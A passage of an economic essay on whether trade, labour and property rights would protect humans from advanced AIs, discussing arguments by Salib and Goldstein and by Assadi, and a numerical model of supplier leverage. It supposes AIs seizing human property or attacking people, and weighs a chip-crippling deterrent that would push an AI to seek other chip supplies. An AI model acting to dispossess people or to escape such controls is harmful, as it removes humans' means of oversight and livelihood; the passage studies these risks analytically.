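In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade can keep the peace only while people have something AIs want. They argue that human work could remain useful even if AIs became better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. Likewise, an AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers and keep the chips for more valuable work. In the decision rule, *k* includes what those chips could have earned elsewhere, so self-supply may cost more than the money spent on robots.

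This depends on what the AI is short of. People need energy to live, but not advanced chips. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy were the scarce input, an AI might prefer to do the work itself and keep the energy that people would have used.

The argument also doesn't show that people could live on what they earned. If a robot could do a repair with chip time and electricity worth $2, nobody could charge much more than $2 for it. Salib and Goldstein think that AIs might pay very well for maintenance because working chips would be valuable to them, but that value would raise a repairer's wage only if nothing cheaper could do the repair. People would also have to keep changing jobs as AIs improved, and Salib and Goldstein expect that some might not keep up, just as some American workers didn't when jobs moved to China in the early 2000s.

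Assadi's case for property rights does not depend on people working, since they could live on income from land and shares. He argues that AIs would respect this property because each would want its own to be safe. He compares people to Alaskans, who own property worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take it, but then owners everywhere would fear they might be next. Similarly, an AI that works today might expect a better one to replace it, and would want to keep its savings when that happened.

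Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, objected that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AIs that produce almost nothing would expect to end up in that group. That is plausible if old AIs become obsolete and keep their savings. It is less plausible if their owners, or the AIs themselves, can upgrade them indefinitely, and Filan suspects that AIs will be easier to upgrade than people.

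Assadi also points to Russia after 1917, where the new government confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. This is good evidence that people produce less when they cannot keep what they earn. It is weaker evidence that taking property from people who no longer produce anything would reduce production. They have no output to cut, so production would fall only if other owners feared the same treatment.

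### Using leverage without ending the dependence

Suppliers can drive a customer away without raising their prices. Suppose they have a 2 per cent chance of stopping work each period, and a stoppage would cost the customer 200, so the expected loss is 4 a period. If they also charge a margin of 6, depending on them costs the customer 10 a period, which is above the limit of 9 for machines that would work at once. The customer should automate, although it would have stayed if the margin were the only cost.

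The same is true if the threat has nothing to do with money. Workers might want to be able to strike over safety, and a government might want to be able to cut off a dangerous AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, because losing those chips would probably hurt AIs more than people. The system might deter an attack, but it would also give even a peaceful AI a reason to seek another source of chips.

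Clear limits on the threat would reduce this problem. If suppliers could stop work only after a court found that the customer had broken a stated rule, a customer that kept the rules might face a 0.2 per cent chance of a mistaken stoppage. Its expected loss would fall from 4 to 0.4, and it would no longer leave over a margin of 6. The suppliers could still cut off a customer that broke the rules, but they could not use the threat to get a higher price.

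Clear limits and low prices can keep a customer only while machines are not much cheaper than people. Suppliers who expect that to change might do better to exchange their bargaining power for a lasting income. Suppose machines will replace them in ten periods whatever they charge. A margin of 9 until then is worth about 72 today, the same as 3.6 a period for ever. If the customer agreed to pay 3.6 a period for ever instead, perhaps as dividends on shares, the exchange would cost it nothing extra. It would owe the money whether or not it automated, so it could not avoid paying by replacing people sooner.

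The suppliers would then depend on the customer to keep paying after it had stopped needing them. A court could enforce the payments for as long as the customer obeyed it. The suppliers would also need a government that still cared about their interests. Binder notes that rulers who get their money from oil wells instead of taxpayers can already ignore their people, and often do.
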